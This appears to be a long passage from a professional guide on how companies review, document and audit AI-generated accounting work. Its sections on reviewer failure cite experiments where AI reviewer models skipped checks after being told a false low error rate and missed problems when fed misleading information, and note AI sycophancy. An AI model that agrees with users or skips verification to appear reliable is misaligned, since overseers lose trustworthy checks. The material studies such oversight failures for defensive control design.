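| Judgment and forecasting | Qualified reviewers; sign-off thresholds; citations for material outputs; a record of dissent; tests against past results; a challenger model | Average percentage error of forecasts; rate of invented content in samples; share of decisions with reviewer sign-off |
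| Knowledge retrieval | Owners for approved sources; human review of summaries for strategic or external use; checks that sources are complete and current; citations | Completeness of citations; share of approved sources covered; share of summaries that needed correction |
| Human–AI collaboration | Acceptable-use rules; training; filters on prompts; limits on sensitive output; verification before anything enters official records; logs | Share of sessions with citations; number of blocked prompts; data leaks; training completion |

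COSO printed the third profile under a second "Knowledge retrieval and summarization" heading. COSO presents the controls as minimum expectations but calls the appendix's examples "illustrative, not exhaustive". KPMG likewise warns that COSO's guidance isn't a complete list of risks or controls.

COSO doesn't set pass marks for the metrics, and several of them can mislead. Its measure of forecast accuracy is the mean absolute percentage error, which is the average size of the misses, each taken as a percentage of the actual result. Suppose Calder's tool forecast cash flow of $12.6 million one year, when the actual figure was $12 million, and $15.4 million another year, when it was $14 million. The errors are 5% and 10%, so the average is 7.5%.

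Both forecasts were too high, but the average doesn't show the direction of the errors. If the tool's $15 million forecast for next year is also about 7% too high, the real figure will be $14 million. With the other assumptions unchanged, the division would then be worth $200 million, and Calder would have to write off $10 million.

A company also needs to decide how it will respond when a metric shows a problem. In one COSO example, a company retrains its forecasting model or returns to an earlier version if forecasts miss by more than a set tolerance for two periods in a row. With a yearly goodwill test, Calder would wait two years before acting under this rule, so it would do better to compare actual cash flows with the forecast every quarter.

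The share of decisions with reviewer sign-off is the weakest metric. It can reach 100% even if no reviewer reads the outputs, and the PCAOB staff say that a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a review is effective. Citation counts have a similar problem, because they include invented citations unless someone tries to open the sources.

COSO's example on knowledge retrieval shows why the coverage of a tool's sources matters. A marketing team used generative AI to summarise competitors' product launches. When one data source stopped updating, the tool kept writing summaries but missed a major competitor's new product. The same could happen in accounting if a research library stopped receiving amendments to the standards. The citations in a memo might then all be genuine but out of date. COSO's remedies included automated checks that the sources were up to date.

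Most of the metrics in the human–AI collaboration profile concern data leaks and training, so they are little help in judging whether a chatbot's answers are right. The valuable part for published accounts is the profile's rule that someone must verify an output before it enters official records.

### How the review changes with the output

The steps stay much the same for every AI output, but the time that each deserves varies.

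| Output | Expectation before reading | Main check | Likely omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text draft | The points and figures it should contain | Trace each figure and claim to a source | A required disclosure, or bad news |
| Extracted data set | The number of documents and rough totals | Compare fields with the signed documents | A whole document, or a later amendment |
| Journal entry | The accounts, amount and date | Compare with the contract or invoice | A related entry, such as a reversal |
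| Estimate | A range and the main reasons for it | Test the assumptions and rebuild the calculation | Contrary evidence or recent events |

A text draft is the easiest AI output to approve too quickly, because a reviewer can read through good prose without stopping to check it. In KPMG's example of the property note, the accounting manager confirms that the draft agrees with the underlying schedules and includes every disclosure the accounting rules require. A checklist is better for finding missing disclosures than reading the draft again. The reviewer should also check words such as "mainly" and "temporary", which make factual claims without a number.

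Unfamiliar documents are a particular risk when a tool extracts data. In a COSO example, a tool that read discount terms from suppliers' contracts recorded "no discount" after one supplier introduced a new template with unusual phrasing. COSO recommends that two people review each new template before the company relies on the tool to read it.

Software can confirm that a journal entry balances, but a balanced entry can still be wrong. For the $600,000 machine contract, an entry that records the whole price as revenue balances, and so does one that defers the $120,000 for servicing. The reviewer has to read the contract to tell which is right. They should also check that the entry is in the correct period and that nobody has already posted it. Elggren and colleagues put manual journal entries in their highest risk tier.

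### Four hundred leases and two reviewers

Companies already use generative AI to extract lease terms, according to *Internal Controls Over Generative AI* (2026), a paper from the consultancy Uniqus. Each item of extracted data is easy to check, but even a careful review will probably miss something across hundreds of documents.

Suppose Calder buys a business with 400 leases and has its AI tool read them all. The tool makes an error in 3% of the leases, or 12. A reviewer compares every lease with the tool's data and catches 70% of the errors. On average, the reviewer finds 8.4 and misses 3.6. These rates are invented, and measured catch rates vary with the task.

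A second reviewer then checks all 400 leases without seeing the first reviewer's work. If this reviewer also catches 70% of the remaining 3.6 errors, about 1.1 are left (400 × 0.03 × 0.3 × 0.3).

That is an average, so the actual number could be zero or three. If errors in different leases are unrelated, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one lease is wrong after both reviews. Under AS 2201, a control can still be effective without working perfectly every time.

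The second review also finds fewer errors than the first, 2.5 compared with 8.4, though each takes about 67 hours at 10 minutes a lease. Calder might make better use of the second reviewer's time by having them check only the largest leases. Reading a monthly rent as quarterly leaves out $400,000 of rent on a small lease, but would leave out $8 million on a five-year lease at $200,000 a month.

The figure of 1.1 holds only if the reviewers are independent, meaning that the second is as likely to catch an error the first missed as any other. Reviewers who both read the tool's summary instead of the leases aren't independent. Suppose the summary repeats the tool's misreading in 3 of the 12 cases. The data and the summary then agree, and neither reviewer can find those three errors without opening the lease. The first reviewer might still catch 8.4 errors, all among the other nine, and the second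 would catch most of the remaining 0.6. After each reviewer had spent 67 hours, about three errors would be left instead of 1.1.

Reviewers who read the signed leases aren't perfectly independent either, because a handwritten amendment on the last page of a bad scan is easy for anyone to miss. Calder should treat 1.1 as the best case. It can get closer to that if the second reviewer works from the documents, without the first reviewer's notes, and in a different order so that they aren't both tired when they reach the same leases.

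### How reviews fail

Some reviewers can't see the evidence behind the AI's output. An approval screen might show an accountant the AI's summary of a contract, while the contract itself is in a legal department system the accountant doesn't have permission to open. The accountant can then judge only whether the summary sounds plausible. A company can test for this in a few minutes by asking each reviewer to open the source documents for three items they recently approved.

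Other reviewers have the documents but too little time. A person who approves 400 leases in an eight-hour day spends 72 seconds on each, which is barely enough to open the file. The 70% catch rate assumed 10 minutes per lease. If Calder needs the work done in a week, it needs two people for the first review alone, or it has to decide openly which leases will get less attention. If a manager only sets a shorter deadline, some leases will still get less attention, but the manager won't know which ones.

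A reviewer can also check every item on a list and still miss what the list leaves out. Suppose the business that Calder bought pays rent to 409 landlords, but its lease folder holds only 400 leases. A perfect review of the 400 would find none of the missing nine. At $10,000 a month each for five years, those nine represent $5.4 million of future rent. The PCAOB notes in AS 2201 that a company can generally overstate a balance by no more than the recorded amount, while an understatement could be larger. To find missing leases, the reviewer has to start from a different record, such as the payments to landlords, and trace each payment to a lease.

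Finally, some companies ask the AI to check its own work. This can catch random slips but is much less useful against a consistent misreading. If the model treats a rent-free period as ordinary rent because of how the clause is worded, it will probably do so again when asked to verify the result, even in a new session. The two answers may therefore agree and both be wrong. A second model from another company may help, although it could make some of the same mistakes. The landlord's bank receipts would settle the question by showing whether the tenant paid any rent in those months.

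## Documenting the review and how auditors test it

A good review record lets a competent accountant who wasn't involved see what the reviewer checked, what they found and why the company adopted its final position. No US rule lists what the record must contain when AI prepared the output. But SEC rules require management to keep evidence that reasonably supports its yearly assessment of internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), and an undocumented review adds almost nothing to that evidence. "You can't stand before a regulator and say that you trusted the machine," John Turner said in an interview summarised in XBRL International's *Why AI raises the stakes for auditors*. Turner heads XBRL International, the organisation behind the XBRL format for digital company reports.

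### What goes in the record

The table gives a reason for each item and shows what a company can leave out for routine drafting.

| Item | Reason to keep it | Routine drafting |
|---|---|---|
| The use and its classification | An auditor can see how much review to expect | Cite the inventory entry |
| Tool and model version | If a version proves faulty, the company can find the outputs it affected | Omit |
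| Prompt and configuration | A leading question or a changed setting can shape the answer | Omit |
| Inputs | They reveal which documents the AI never received | Omit |
| Original output | Without it, nobody can tell what the reviewer changed | Omit |
| Sources checked | They distinguish checking the output from reading it | Keep |
| Exceptions | Someone has to resolve each one | Keep those that affect a published figure or claim |
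| Changes made | An auditor can follow the figure from the AI's output to the accounts | Omit changes of style |
| Reasons for the conclusion | They are the best evidence that a person made the judgment | Omit if the draft involves no judgment |
| Names of the reviewer and position owner, with dates | The auditor knows whom to ask and whether the review came before publication | Keep |

For a judgment, the record should also include the reviewer's provisional view and the time they wrote it.

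Recording the prompt matters most in accounting research. At a recent conference of the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, members of one audience said research was their broadest use of AI. The AICPA's *Accounting Research & AI* (2026) warns that accountants can rely too much on AI, which is prone to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. If the record includes the prompt, an auditor can see whether the accountant asked an open question or asked the tool to defend an answer.

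People usually edit an AI draft in the same file, so the original output is easy to lose. Once it is overwritten, nobody can tell whether the reviewer changed revenue by $16 million or only moved a comma.

EY's *COSO 2026 and the governance shift in AI-enabled decision-making* reads COSO's guidance as requiring the record to exist within the reporting period in which the company relies on the judgment. On that reading, an explanation written after the close doesn't count as evidence, so reviewers should write the record as they work.

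The shorter record for routine drafting is safe only if a reviewer traces every figure and claim to a source before publication and the draft doesn't settle an accounting question. Similarly, *AI in audit* (2025), from the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), says an audit team that checks all of a research tool's outputs against the cited sources may not need to document as much about the tool. The FRC wrote this for auditors and calls it non-prescriptive, so companies can apply it only by analogy.

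US bank examiners consider what an AI system can do as well as how sophisticated it is. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* gives the example of a simple agent that can start transactions, which might pose more risk than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts. Investors read management commentary, unlike an internal draft, so a company should keep the list of sources for it even when it does not keep the prompt.

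### A specimen record

Calder Equipment, a hypothetical company, needs a memo on the attachments it resells. It records $18 million a year in revenue from them if it controls them before they reach the customer, and $2 million if it doesn't. An accountant asks an AI tool to write the memo, and a manager named Osei reviews it.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Revenue memo on resold attachments, inventory entry 14. Needs an independent conclusion. |
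| Tool | Research assistant, version 4.2, with the standing instructions of 1 July |
| Prompt | Asked for arguments for and against Calder having control. Full text attached. |
| Inputs | Supply agreement of 1 July; sales for July and August |
| Provisional view | 14 September, 10:20, before opening the memo: probably $18 million, because Calder holds the stock. Unsure who loses if it doesn't sell. |
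| Original output | Memo saved 14 September, 09:05. Says Calder has control and should report $18 million. |
| Sources checked | The whole agreement; six customer invoices; all payments to the manufacturer; the three paragraphs of the accounting standard that the memo cites |
| Exceptions | The agreement makes payment due on delivery, but Calder has paid only for attachments it has sold. Purchasing then produced a side letter of 8 July, which the tool never received. |
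| Changes | Osei reversed the conclusion. The preparer corrected the revenue entries and the draft note. |
| Reasons | Under the side letter, Calder pays only after a sale and can return unsold stock. The manufacturer can also move the stock to other dealers. Calder holds the attachments but doesn't control them, so its revenue is $2 million. |
| Names | Reviewer: D. Osei, technical accounting manager, 15 September. Position owner: M. Lindqvist, controller, 17 September. |

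Many companies would have kept only the line "Reviewed and approved. D. Osei, 15 September." Osei could have written that after spending four hours on the agreement or four minutes on the memo, and it would look the same if Calder had wrongly adopted the $18 million. When the auditor asked about it in February, the only other evidence would be Osei's memory.

The full record also shows that Osei's first view was wrong, but that is no reason to leave it out. Osei and the tool had reached the same answer from the same incomplete documents, and the payments exposed the problem. Editing the record to make the reviewer look right from the start would hide the most useful part of the review.

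### Retention, confidentiality and answers that change

Audit firms must keep their working papers on listed US companies for seven years. The SEC's rules on management's evidence don't set a period, but seven years is a sensible choice because questions about an audit may also concern the company's records. Some AI services delete conversations much sooner, so the preparer should export the prompt and output the same day. If a lawsuit or investigation begins, the company has to suspend its normal deletion schedule, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime.

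A detailed record can expose confidential information. The credit loss file, for example, may name a distributor that is struggling to pay, and almost any file from the close contains results that investors haven't seen. Calder can limit who opens these files and link to a fixed version of each contract instead of copying it, but the auditor will still need access to the files and the linked contracts.

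The company also has to consider what information staff enter into the tool. CalCPA, the California accountants' society, warns public accountants that they may breach their duty of confidentiality by uploading client data to an outside AI platform without the client's consent and a suitable data agreement. A company's own accountants can face a similar problem if a customer's contract restricts who may see its terms.

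An AI answer may be impossible to reproduce, because the vendor may have retired the model, and even an unchanged model can respond differently to the same prompt. Accounting Today's *Auditors, management prepare for AI impact on financial data* says this inconsistency makes AI hard to test for auditors, who are used to processes with consistent results. Asking the model afterwards to explain its answer doesn't solve the problem, because the explanation is a new output and may not describe how the model produced the original answer.

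Calder can save enough for somebody to repeat the human review. An auditor who has the attachments memo, the agreement and the side letter doesn't need the tool to produce the same memo again. Calder could still run the prompt ten times while the model is available. If seven answers supported $18 million and three supported $2 million, the reviewer would know that the question needed more work. Ten matching answers would be weaker evidence than they seem, because every run would have lacked the side letter.

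### How an auditor tests the review

Calder's auditor tests the review as well as the revenue figure. The auditor first tests the review's design, which is whether the procedure would catch a material error if competent people with enough authority followed it. A procedure that has the reviewer read the AI's memo but not the contract would fail this test. The auditor then tests whether people at Calder actually followed the procedure.

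The PCAOB ranks the available tests by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and re-performance.

In an inquiry, the auditor might ask Osei what would have justified reporting $18 million. Someone who did the work can probably answer without the file. The auditor also needs to ask about AI that the reviewer may not know about. The Center for Audit Quality, a US body that represents audit firms, includes outside service providers' use of generative AI in its questions about how companies track the technology. Inquiry alone is never enough evidence that a control works.

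In observation, the auditor watches a review take place and can see whether Osei opens the contract before the memo, although people tend to be more careful when an auditor is watching. In inspection, the auditor reads the record, opens the side letter and checks that the computer's timestamps match the dates.

In re-performance, an auditor repeats the review using the original memo and its sources, then compares the results with Osei's. This is another reason to save the original output. If Calder had kept only the corrected memo, the auditor would have no errors to look for and couldn't test whether the review can catch them.

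An auditor gets more evidence by testing a control over a longer period and closer to the year-end. If the auditor tests Calder's contract reviews in September and the vendor changes the model in November, the auditor has to decide what further evidence is needed for the rest of the year. If Calder introduces a monthly review in November, it will have taken place only twice by 31 December, which may be too few times to support a conclusion.

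The auditor may use tests by Calder's internal auditors if those auditors are competent and objective, but needs to do more of the work directly as the risk rises. The auditor could place little reliance on a test by the finance systems manager who configured the tool. Calder should test its reviews before the auditor does. COSO (2026) says its guidance includes starter templates for control testing.

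### Why a correct number isn't enough

Suppose an AI tool reads contracts correctly 97% of the time and the reviewer approves everything unread. An auditor who picks 25 contracts at random and checks only the final figures has about a 47% chance of finding no errors (0.97^25). The auditor could then conclude that the review works, even though the reviewer checked nothing.

The auditor therefore needs evidence of what the reviewer did, particularly in cases where the AI was wrong. If there are no such cases, the auditor has to check whether the reviewer opened the sources and followed up on anything unusual. Under AS 2201, a material weakness may exist even when the financial statements contain no material misstatement.

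It generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control has failed than that it works, but a single mistake doesn't prove failure. An auditor who finds one missed signature in 25 reviews will ask why it happened before deciding whether the control failed.

### The AICPA's practice aid and the PCAOB's position

The AICPA published a practice aid on AI in financial statement audits in October 2026. It covers companies' use of AI in financial reporting or controls, and auditors' use of AI in their own work (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA Practice Aid Provides Guidance to Auditors on AI Use*). A practice aid helps auditors apply existing standards and doesn't create new ones. The AICPA sets US audit standards mainly for unlisted companies, while the PCAOB sets them for listed ones.

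Bacudo (2026), in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, explains that the part of the guidance on companies' use of AI advises auditors to find out early in an audit how far the company relies on AI, including indirectly through other departments. Auditors should also consider how AI differs from standard automation. The quality, accuracy, completeness, relevance and diversity of an AI system's data affect whether auditors can rely on it. The risks in the practice aid include invented content, bias and answers that nobody can explain.

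Bacudo reports that the AICPA plans to expand this part. The additions will cover how auditors should judge the risk of a material misstatement at a company that uses AI, and how they should weigh the evidence the company gives them. These topics would most help an auditor faced with Osei's record. For now, a company can use the practice aid to predict an auditor's questions, but would be unwise to treat it as a list of sufficient evidence.

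Auditors may use AI for some of this testing, for example to search thousands of review records for suspiciously fast approvals. The auditors remain responsible for the conclusions. If the auditor's tool and the company's tool use the same model, agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

The PCAOB has no separate standard for testing a company's AI-assisted controls. CalCPA noted in August that older standards still largely govern AI in auditing. In April, when the PCAOB asked for comments on its priorities, board member George Botic specifically invited views on updating audit standards as AI spreads through financial reporting and audits, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*. The Journal of Accountancy's summary of the agenda the PCAOB later published includes projects on fraud, auditor independence and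 going concern, but none named for AI. Audit firms unsure how to apply a standard can ask the PCAOB's staff.

But the PCAOB is changing how it supervises audit firms. Its standard on firms' quality control systems takes effect on 15 December 2026. In *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*, Vien describes plans for inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on quality control systems. Inspectors may then be less likely to examine how one team tested Calder's review and more likely to ask whether the firm has a sound method for all its clients.

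*What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026) reports that the PCAOB also created a "Super Intelligence Unit" in November as one of five specialised enforcement units. The PCAOB can discipline audit firms but not the companies they audit. SEC and PCAOB leaders may say more about AI when they speak at an AICPA conference, due to take place on 7–9 December (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026).

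### Rating a failed review

A failed review is a control deficiency, and its severity decides who has to hear about it.

| Rating | Meaning | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiency | The control's design or operation doesn't let staff prevent or detect misstatements in time | The auditor tells management |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for those who oversee reporting | The auditor also tells the audit committee |
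| Material weakness | A reasonable possibility that the company won't prevent or detect a material misstatement in time | Management must report that ICFR is ineffective |

Under AS 2201, the severity of a control deficiency depends on how likely the controls are to miss a misstatement and how large that misstatement could be. The auditor considers how much judgment the figure requires and how much money passes through the account, but doesn't have to put a percentage on the likelihood. Several smaller deficiencies in the same account can add up to a material weakness.

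A compensating control may reduce the severity of a control deficiency if it is precise enough. But if the auditor finds a material misstatement that the company's controls would have missed, that is an indicator of a material weakness.

### A material weakness with no misstatement

From July to December, Calder delivers 120 machines under contracts worth $600,000 each, of which $120,000 is for two years of servicing. An AI tool reads each contract and splits the price between machine and servicing. A reviewer is supposed to check every split against the signed contract. Half of the contracts use a template that Calder introduced in July, and nobody has tested the tool on it.

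In January the auditor inspects the review records and finds the same note, "reviewed and approved", 120 times. The logs show that the reviewer approved each month's 20 contracts in about four minutes and never opened a contract. Two Calder accountants then read all 120 contracts and find that the AI split every price correctly, and revenue is right to the dollar.

The auditor rates the failure by considering the misstatement it could have caused. By year-end, the contracts have run for three months on average, so Calder has earned $15,000 of the servicing on each and still owes $105,000 of it. If the tool had missed the servicing clause in the new template, it would have overstated revenue by $6.3 million (60 × $105,000), above Calder's $5 million materiality threshold.

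At year-end, the controller does a second check, comparing servicing revenue with the number of machines under contract and investigating any gap above $1 million. But a tool that missed the clause would have put the whole price into machine revenue. Servicing revenue would have been only $900,000 too low (60 × $15,000), so the controller wouldn't have investigated. A $6.3 million error could have passed both controls, so the auditor would probably rate the failure as a material weakness.

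A lower limit could change the rating. If the controller investigated gaps above $500,000, the comparison would reveal the problem after the tool had misread 34 contracts and while the overstatement was still about $3.6 million. The auditor might then rate the failure a significant deficiency, because the audit committee would still want to know that a reviewer had skipped six months of checks. If the reviewer had skipped only five contracts and checked the rest, the exposure would be $525,000 and the failure might be an ordinary deficiency.

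Calder's managers could reasonably argue that a misreading was never likely, because the tool read all 60 of the new contracts correctly. The auditor can answer that nobody knew it would do so when Calder relied on it, and that a vendor update could have introduced a misreading in any month. The managers would have a much better case if they had tested the tool on the new template in July and prevented the vendor from changing the model, since those steps would themselves have been controls. Two good auditors could still disagree about how likely a misreading was.

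Reading the 120 contracts in January supports the revenue figure, and the auditor may well give a clean opinion on the financial statements. But the reading came too late to fix the control, which wasn't working on 31 December. If Calder had discovered the problem in September and carried out proper reviews for the next three months, it might have avoided reporting a material weakness.

### The cost of the paperwork

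Writing records takes time that reviewers could spend reviewing. Calder's accrual tool posts 200 entries a month, or 2,400 a year. A ten-minute record for each would take 400 hours a year, mostly for amounts that invoices will confirm within weeks. One record for each monthly batch, showing the sample and any exceptions, would give the auditor nearly as much evidence. The FRC also warns that too much documentation in audit files can take time away from work that would improve quality more.

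A worse problem is that reviewers may focus on completing the form instead of doing the review. If a template has 30 boxes, a tired reviewer can tick all 30 without reading the contract, and the result looks better than an honest half-page of notes. The reviewer might even ask an AI tool to write the reasons for the conclusion, which would leave the file with a fluent account of a judgment that no person had made.

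Companies have good reason to keep records of their reviews, because an auditor can't tell a careful review from a careless one without evidence. They already have too little of this evidence. O'Bannon reports that BDO's survey found confidence in AI running ahead of the documentation needed to support the results.

Software can save the version, prompt, inputs and original output automatically, which takes almost no staff time. The reviewer should write down the sources, exceptions and reasons themselves, and a few plain sentences are enough. An auditor who suspects that someone else wrote them can ask the reviewer to explain the decision without looking at the file.

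## Evidence on whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Human reviewers catch some AI errors and miss many. In the experiment closest to financial reporting, finance and human resources managers found about 41% of the errors researchers planted in business documents. Field evidence suggests that AI saves accountants a lot of time, but is less informative about errors. Many of the figures in the trade press come from surveys of what executives believe about errors, which don't measure how often errors happen.

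### Accountants using AI at work

Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, studied generative AI in everyday bookkeeping. Working with a vendor of AI accounting software, they surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and midsize companies. The surveys took place in November 2024 and March 2025, according to an economist's blog post, *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025). Almost all the respondents used the vendor's software, so they weren't a random sample of the profession.

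Accountants who used AI finished the monthly close 7.5 days sooner than those who didn't, about two weeks after month-end instead of about three. They also spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or roughly 3.5 hours less in a 40-hour week. Large listed companies usually close their books faster than that already, so they have fewer days to save.

Choi and Xie also found that AI users supported 55% more clients a week. CFO Brew (2025) reports that the number of unique clients did not differ significantly, so AI users may have served the same clients more often instead of taking on new ones.

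The ledgers of companies whose accountants used AI were 12% more detailed, measured by the number of different accounts in use. Murray (2025) explains in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* that an accountant might, for example, split "payroll" into bonuses, benefits and meals. The extra detail helps anyone who analyses the figures, but it doesn't show that the entries are accurate. A ledger would be just as detailed if the software wrongly put a $900 repair bill under "bonuses".

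All of these compare people who chose to use AI with people who didn't. Accountants who adopt new software early may have been faster and better organised to begin with. Choi and Xie therefore ran a small pilot experiment that assigned AI help at random. Participants with AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately than those without. This is better evidence that AI helps, but it doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes the accountants caught, because it compares accountants using AI with accountants working alone.

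The results on overriding the AI come closer to answering that question. The software attaches a confidence score to each suggestion. When the score was low, experienced accountants tended to step in, while junior staff were more likely to accept the suggestion anyway. CFO Dive quotes the researchers as saying that less experienced accountants may under-use the AI's suggestions as well as over-rely on them.

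Experience didn't completely solve the problem. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that accountants in general still tended to follow the AI when it suggested conflicting categories for an uncertain transaction. Experienced accountants used the software more than others did for categorising transactions and less for accruals, which need more judgment.

These findings apply best to high-volume work with a right answer, such as Calder's matching of receipts to invoices. Murray reports that the accountants used AI mainly for bookkeeping and hardly at all for valuation. The findings give a company reasonable grounds to send low-confidence items to experienced staff, but little evidence about whether a controller would catch a bad growth rate in a goodwill forecast.

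### How often AI gets accounting work wrong

A reviewer's misses matter more when the AI makes more errors. Two benchmarks from 2026, each a fixed set of tasks with graded answers, give some idea of the AI error rate.

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI models on 45 tasks that junior auditors do, such as tracing recorded sales to invoices and shipping records. Several of the researchers work for the audit software firm Modus. Each task came with an average of 179 files from an invented company and a template that set out the procedures to follow. Licensed accountants prepared or reviewed the reference answers. Each task had about ten applicable criteria, and a model passed only if it met all of them.

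Each model tried each of the 45 tasks eight times. The best model passed 69% of the tasks on a single attempt, but it passed all eight attempts on only 20 tasks (44%).

The model's errors were concentrated in certain tasks. If it had had a 69% chance of passing each attempt at every task, it would have passed all eight attempts on only about 5% of tasks (0.69^8). It did so on 44%, so it must have been very reliable on some tasks and much less reliable on others. A company that knew which of its own tasks were in each group could concentrate its reviewers on the unreliable ones, but it can't learn this from the benchmark because its files and templates differ from the benchmark's.

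A workpaper could pass and still contain errors, because the graders checked only a sample of it. The files were also tidier than most real ones, because Huang and colleagues tried to limit common errors and ambiguities in the documents. Both factors could make the models look better than they would at Calder. But one wrong item out of ten was enough to fail an otherwise useful workpaper.

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the work of a company's own accountants. The models had to reconcile accounts, accrue expenses, post transactions and produce reports, using an accounting system, spreadsheets and PDFs. Mercor, which builds tests and training data for AI developers, created the 160 tasks with the finance software company Ramp.

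The results were much worse. Claude Fable 5, the leading model, met 56.4% of the grading criteria on average. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully correct on all eight attempts, and the best any model did was to get 21.5% fully correct at least once.

The two tests used different tasks and scoring, so the gap between their results doesn't mean that AI is better at auditing than at accounting. AI developers have also released newer models since Benchek and colleagues published their results in July. But in both tests, the output was often partly right, which makes it hard to review. Anyone would reject a nonsensical reconciliation, but to find one wrong item among ten, a reviewer has to check them all.

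### Managers reviewing documents with planted errors

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in documents to measure what share of the errors reviewers caught. The researchers, from Boston University and the research institute of the consulting firm BCG, recruited managers, directors and executives in finance and HR. Finance managers reviewed budget documents, and HR managers reviewed job descriptions. Each person had 20 minutes to check five documents.

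Everyone in the same field got the same documents, but the researchers told them different things about the author. One group heard that the managers had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Another heard that the drafts came from "ALEX-3", an AI employee who reported to them. The rest heard that the author was a human employee called Alex.

The final sample had 813 people, of whom 713 submitted reviews. In the AI-tool group, managers caught 41% of the planted errors on average. The example of Calder's 400 leases used a catch rate of 70%, which left 3.6 of the 12 errors after one review. At 41%, about seven would be left.

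Automation bias doesn't seem to explain the low rate, because managers caught about the same share of errors, on average, when they thought a person had written the documents. They may have been poor at finding errors in four minutes per document. If so, a company that replaces junior accountants with AI and keeps its managers' reviews unchanged can't assume that those reviews were very good before the switch.

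Managers also had trouble judging their own performance. They could ask for an additional review, which earned them money if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and cost them money if they had caught most of them. In the AI-tool group, only about 58% made the right choice, not much better than chance. A reviewer's confidence in an estimate is therefore weak evidence that the review worked.

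#### Calling the AI an employee

The description of the author did matter for some managers. In a survey before the experiment, 23% said their organisation already listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. In this group, managers who saw the author described as an AI tool caught 37% of the errors, while those who saw it described as an AI employee caught about 30%.

The managers who supervised "ALEX-3" also took less responsibility for the documents. They assigned about nine percentage points less of the accountability to themselves and eight points more to the AI system. The share who asked for another review, even when it could cost them money, rose from 50% to about 72%. These managers were checking less themselves and leaving more to the next reviewer. If that reviewer assumes the first review was careful, the two reviews together may catch fewer errors than one good review.

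This result is less certain than the overall catch rate. The label had no significant effect across the whole sample, and each group had only about 55 of these managers if their share in the experiment matched the survey. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that 18% fewer errors were found but doesn't mention that this figure applies to a subgroup. The 16% in other accounts comes from a combined score that also counts false alarms.

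#### How far the 41% carries over

About half the sample worked in finance, including CFOs and controllers, so the participants were similar to the people who review AI outputs at Calder. The task was less similar, because the managers were reviewing budgets and job descriptions for a made-up employer, with nothing at stake except a small payment. Calder's credit manager knows the customers, can phone the sales team and may have to defend the allowance to an auditor, all of which should raise the catch rate.

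Other differences could lower the rate at which reviewers catch errors in practice. Someone who volunteers for a document review with a 20-minute limit expects to find errors, but a controller who has just seen 30 correct accruals in a row may not. Researchers also have to plant errors that they can define and score, while an error in practice may come from a missing side letter, which leaves nothing on the page to find.

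Calder therefore shouldn't use 41% in its own calculations as if it had been measured on Calder's staff. The figure is better treated as a reason not to assume 90% without evidence.

### When reviewers make good output worse

Reviewers can also "correct" something that was already right. Wiles and colleagues measured this by counting how many of the managers' flags pointed to real errors. In organisations without AI agents on their charts, about 71% of the flags in the AI-tool group were right, and the rest marked text that had no planted error.

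Combined with the catch rate, this means that for every ten planted errors, managers found about four and wrongly flagged nearly two other items. A wrong flag does little harm if it only sends somebody back to the source document, but it does more if the reviewer changes the figure without checking it. At Calder, a reviewer could overwrite a correct rent because it looked too high compared with the lease above it.

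*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) provides some evidence against the worry that humans with the final say will override good AI advice for poor reasons. It describes a field experiment at a large European savings bank, where customers received investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI and a human banker together. The banker had the final say over the joint advice.

Investment advice resembles an accounting forecast in that nobody can look up the right answer at the time. But a banker reviewing the advice has no reporting deadline, and wouldn't lose a bonus over a write-off, as the managers of Calder's acquired division might.

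### What helps reviewers catch more

#### Opening the sources

Whether reviewers look at the evidence at all may matter more than their ability. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment on reviewers who could look up the figures in a draft before it went to a client. The reviewers were apparently AI models working from written instructions, so the percentages don't directly measure how people perform. The pattern is still useful because the researchers could see exactly which lines each reviewer looked up.

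In one version, the researchers told the reviewers that the drafter made errors 3% of the time, when the true rate was 30%. In 29 of 40 reviews, the reviewer looked up nothing. When the researchers gave the true rate, every reviewer looked something up. A wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the drafts when reviewers were told the false rate and in none when they were told the true rate.

Across all versions of the experiment, reviewers corrected the wrong figure all 20 times they looked up a line that exposed it. All 16 errors they missed were in reviews where they never looked at such a line. The researchers estimate that misplaced trust saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes of later repairs.

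A vendor's promise of 99% accuracy could have the same effect on Calder's staff. Managers who want to quote an accuracy rate to reviewers should use one that Calder measured on its own documents.

#### Confidence scores

Choi and Xie's results suggest that a visible confidence score helps experienced accountants decide where to step in. But this only works if low scores coincide with errors. A reviewer would be less likely to check a misread servicing clause if it had a high score.

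*Counting the Bandages* cites a 2026 experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues on AI models that review computer code. Misleading information attached to the code made the models miss problems. Warning them about it didn't restore their performance, but removing it did. People may respond differently, but removing such information is easy to try. If Calder hasn't tested its lease tool's scores against signed leases, it can hide the scores from the reviewer until they have finished.

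#### Clear accountability

Among managers whose employers listed AI agents on the organisation chart, a weaker sense of responsibility went together with weaker checking. This fits the case for giving every final position a named owner, though the researchers didn't test whether naming one improves detection. In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Emma Wiles similarly recommends that a person own every agent and answer for its errors. Calder could also avoid giving its tools human names and job titles, which costs nothing.

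#### Time and an independent view

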